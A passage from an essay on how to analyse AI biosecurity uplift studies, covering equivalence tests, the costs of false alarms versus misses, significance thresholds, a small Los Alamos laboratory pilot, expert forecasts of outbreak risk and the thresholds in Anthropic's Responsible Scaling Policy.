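The method is well established in medicine. ICH E9, a 1998 international guideline for drug trials published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, defines an equivalence trial as one meant to show that two treatments differ by a clinically unimportant amount. A noninferiority trial is meant to show only that the new treatment is not meaningfully worse. Uplift studies need a similar one-sided test, because the danger is a model that makes attackers more successful.

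In the five-step example, AI multiplies the estimated chance of finishing by 2.49. With a 5% error rate, the upper limit is

2.49 × exp(1.645 × 0.577) ≈ 6.4.

The study therefore rules out a tenfold gain but not a fivefold or twofold one. It also doesn't establish that there was any gain, since the matching lower limit, 0.96, is below 1.

Small studies can sometimes do better than this. If AI made no difference, a study with 25 people per arm would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a fivefold gain. It would have only about a 30% chance of ruling out a doubling, and raising that to 80% would take about 130 people per arm. (These figures assume independent steps and one attempt at each.)

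Evaluators should first decide how large a gain across the whole pathway would matter, then use that to set the threshold for each step. A 1.38-fold gain at each of five steps multiplies to a fivefold gain overall. If evaluators accept any gain short of a doubling at each of those steps, they accept an overall gain of up to 32-fold.

The comparison group also matters, because small gains between successive models can accumulate. Suppose a company worries about a doubling in the chance of success, and each of three successive models raises that chance by a factor of 1.5 over the previous one. No single comparison reaches the threshold, but the total gain is a factor of 3.4. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, and experts in that study wanted researchers to choose baselines that match the decision being made.

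### What does each mistake cost?

Let F be the cost of restricting a harmless model and M the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted, each compared with the right decision. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × F with restrictions and p × M without them. Restrictions are worthwhile when

M/F > (1 − p)/p.

The table applies this to the five-step example, with a flat prior and independent steps.

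| Gain that matters | Chance that the true gain is larger | Ruled out at the 5% level? | Restrict if a miss costs at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any gain | 94% | No | 0.06 times a false alarm |
| Doubling | 65% | No | 0.5 times |
| Fivefold | 11% | No | 8 times |
| Tenfold | 0.8% | Yes | 120 times |

A company that worries about a doubling should restrict this model even if it thinks a false alarm is somewhat worse than a miss. A company that worries only about a fivefold gain should restrict it if a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm. The equivalence test rules out a tenfold gain, but a company that thinks a miss would be a thousand times as bad as a false alarm should still restrict the model.

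Significance tests imply a ratio between how bad a false alarm is and how bad a miss is, though few people choose that ratio deliberately. With a flat prior, waiting for p < 0.05 before acting means waiting until the probability of a gain exceeds 95%, which makes sense if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. An equivalence test at the same level clears a model only when the probability of a gain that matters is below 5%, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For catastrophic risks, the second ratio seems much closer to what most people believe.

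Evaluators have to commit to these choices in advance because the result is easy to steer. Someone who has seen the estimate of 2.5 and wants to release the model could set the threshold that matters at a threefold gain, which has a 37% chance, while someone who wants restrictions could set it at a doubling. The choice of prior leaves just as much room to steer the result, as the earlier comparison of sceptical priors showed.

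False alarms also do harm, because a safeguard that blocks dangerous biology questions will block some students and researchers as well. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic presumably thought that most of the blocked requests were harmless, so the earlier version had been greatly hindering legitimate users for little benefit.

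The episode also shows that restrictions can be broader or narrower. Narrower safeguards that stop just as much misuse make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If they cut F by 85%, a company worried about a fivefold gain should adopt them once the harm from a miss reaches about 1.2 times the original F, instead of eight times.

### How strong should the evidence be?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes requiring a p-value below 0.005, a much stricter threshold than usual, for any new claim about what AI causes. Its reasons are that early studies in a young field set precedents, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and companies and governments act on the results. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and very large registered studies.

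Suppose evaluators run 1,000 studies like the five-step example, using Stouffer's combined test with independent steps. In 50 of them the model really gives the gain in the example, and in the other 950 it gives no gain.

| Threshold | Real gains found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 39 | 190 | 17% |

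At the usual threshold of 0.05, two out of three announcements that "AI helps" would be wrong, which is a good reason to be strict about published claims, especially when dangerous models are rare. But this threshold also misses 42 of the 50 real gains. Raising it to 0.20 would find about 15 more of them and add about 142 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does roughly ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

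Evaluators who hold claims to a strict standard need not treat weaker results as reassuring. The same guidelines recommend reporting exact p-values with labels such as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of calling results significant or not. They also recommend setting a threshold for practical importance beforehand, matching the main outcome to the deployment decision, and considering equivalence tests for small or null effects. An evaluator could follow all of these recommendations and still advise safeguards based on a suggestive result.

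Drug regulators already treat safety outcomes differently from claims that a drug works. Under ICH E9, corrections for multiple tests are appropriate for safety data, but "the Type II error is usually of more concern", that is, the error of missing a real effect. OpenAI took a similar view of false negatives in 2024. The FDA guideline prefers confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty about rare events, and uses p-values partly to flag differences that deserve a closer look. If a drug looks toxic in one respect, researchers should check whether related observations also suggest toxicity. Results that favour AI on all five steps would be a reason for the same kind of follow-up.

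Trials usually count everybody in the group to which they were assigned, including people who didn't take the drug. Those people dilute the measured effect, which makes the analysis cautious when the aim is to show that a drug works. The guideline also warns that when the aim is to show that there is no important difference, this dilution makes it easier to reach the conclusion the researchers want. Uplift studies can have the same problem. If half of the AI arm in the five-step example had ignored the AI, the ratio of completion rates would have fallen from 2.5 to about 1.7.

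ICH E9 recommends also planning an analysis of the people who followed the protocol. This second analysis has its own bias, since people who use AI heavily may differ from those who don't, but a claim of "no uplift" is more convincing if both analyses support it.

### What can ten people show?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study mentioned at the start, argues against testing hypotheses at all. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five to use only the internet. The task was a harmless three-day exercise with bacteria. Each day's work depended on success the day before, and people who failed could try a second time. Experts helped participants who got stuck.

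| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All three days, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three days, within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final product confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

(The text of the paper mentions one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, but its total of three and its table of individual results imply two.)

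The ratio between the groups is 3 for first attempts, 1.3 after second attempts, and 1.5 for confirmed products. Even the largest of these differences would arise by chance about 26% of the time. Under the 0.005 standard, the result would have counted as evidence of an effect only if all five people in one group had succeeded and nobody in the other had.

The researchers argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather record what goes wrong at each part of the task and how people use the AI. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that the interaction between a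 person, an AI system and laboratory equipment could be a good place for a safeguard, which they could not have learned from a p-value.

Their approach gets a lot of information out of a few people and can explain why a gain occurs, but it is less useful for deciding how large the gain is. The researchers say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go or no-go answer from such studies, but a company about to release a model has to choose its safeguards. Without a threshold, readers can also see what they expected in a description of the results. For example, the paper describes this pilot's results as "consistent with" uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift.

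The researchers recommend that future studies use tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks would clearly show a large new capability, but the floor effect would make them poor at detecting small gains.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Luca Righetti helped run the 2025 laboratory trial and wrote the account of it that METR published. He thinks controlled trials, which he calls perhaps "first among equals", deserve more weight than other evidence but shouldn't decide the matter alone. A trial may underestimate how much AI would help people with more practice or better tools than the participants had.

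Timing is another problem, because companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Righetti proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are reliable. In the meantime, a company might operate at a somewhat higher risk for a few months, then tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. He accepts this only where misuse is unlikely and the company can reverse its decision. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a developer of open models should require stronger evidence of safety before release.

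Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts after an alarming result will have to choose between delaying a release and relying on something untested. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless questions, so that a false alarm does less harm. These practical reasons for starting early seem right to me, but a company still needs to decide when it must switch on a safeguard it has built.

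### What would a laboratory gain mean for outbreaks?

Righetti recommends that researchers record predictions before a trial ends, so everyone can see how surprising the result was. For the 2025 trial, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median predictions of how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

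| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the result, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups could be partly noise.

Respondents also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems appropriate for a trial with nine finishers and a pooled estimate that still suggested a gain.

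The most useful question for a decision was about a future trial. If AI raised the share of people who completed the tasks fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%, roughly double the original figure. If half of participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. So a company that considers a doubling of outbreak risk unacceptable has some reason to treat a fivefold laboratory gain as the size that matters.

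These figures also give a rough estimate of the added damage to expect despite a non-significant result. If an outbreak of this kind cost $1 trillion, an increase in its annual probability from 0.3% to 0.7% would add $4 billion a year in expected damage. The five-step example leaves an 11% chance of an increase that large, which comes to about $450 million a year. Comparing this damage with the cost of safeguards requires a similar estimate of that cost, which is hard to find.

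The forecasts are judgements about a hypothetical trial, and they don't isolate the effect of AI on novices. A forecaster told that novices now do five times as well might also conclude that AI helps experts more than expected. An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a steeper increase. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because their questions and respondents differed, but a company could justify quite different thresholds by choosing between them.

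### Does Anthropic's policy say how to combine the steps?

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has no rule for combining results from separate steps. A model passes one of the policy's thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, but the policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

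Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had firmer consequences but left a similar gap. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One version allowed deployment under the existing protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but someone still had to judge what distance was sufficient.

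This flexibility is reasonable because models quickly become too capable for existing tests, and a formula written for last year's tests could force a bad decision. The current policy also sensibly puts the burden of proof on developers. It recommends that they make a strong argument that their products and model weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This resembles an equivalence test without a stated margin. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks.

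The policy is more exact elsewhere. For AI that speeds up AI research, it counts a doubling of the rate of progress as a dramatic acceleration. For novel weapons, it suggests comparing a team that has the model with one that has only the best AI of 2023, so that small gains from successive models don't add up unnoticed. Anthropic could be similarly exact about uplift along a threat pathway.

For the five-step example, the company's written rule could be to add safeguards whenever the probability of a fivefold gain in completing the pathway exceeds 5%, using a flat prior and a stated method for handling correlated steps. If the steps are independent, the probability given the data is 11%, so the company would add safeguards even though no step is significant. If a study of the same size found success rates of 50% in both arms at every step, the probability would be about 0.5%, and the company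 would not add safeguards. People could object that 5% is too strict or too lax before the study began.
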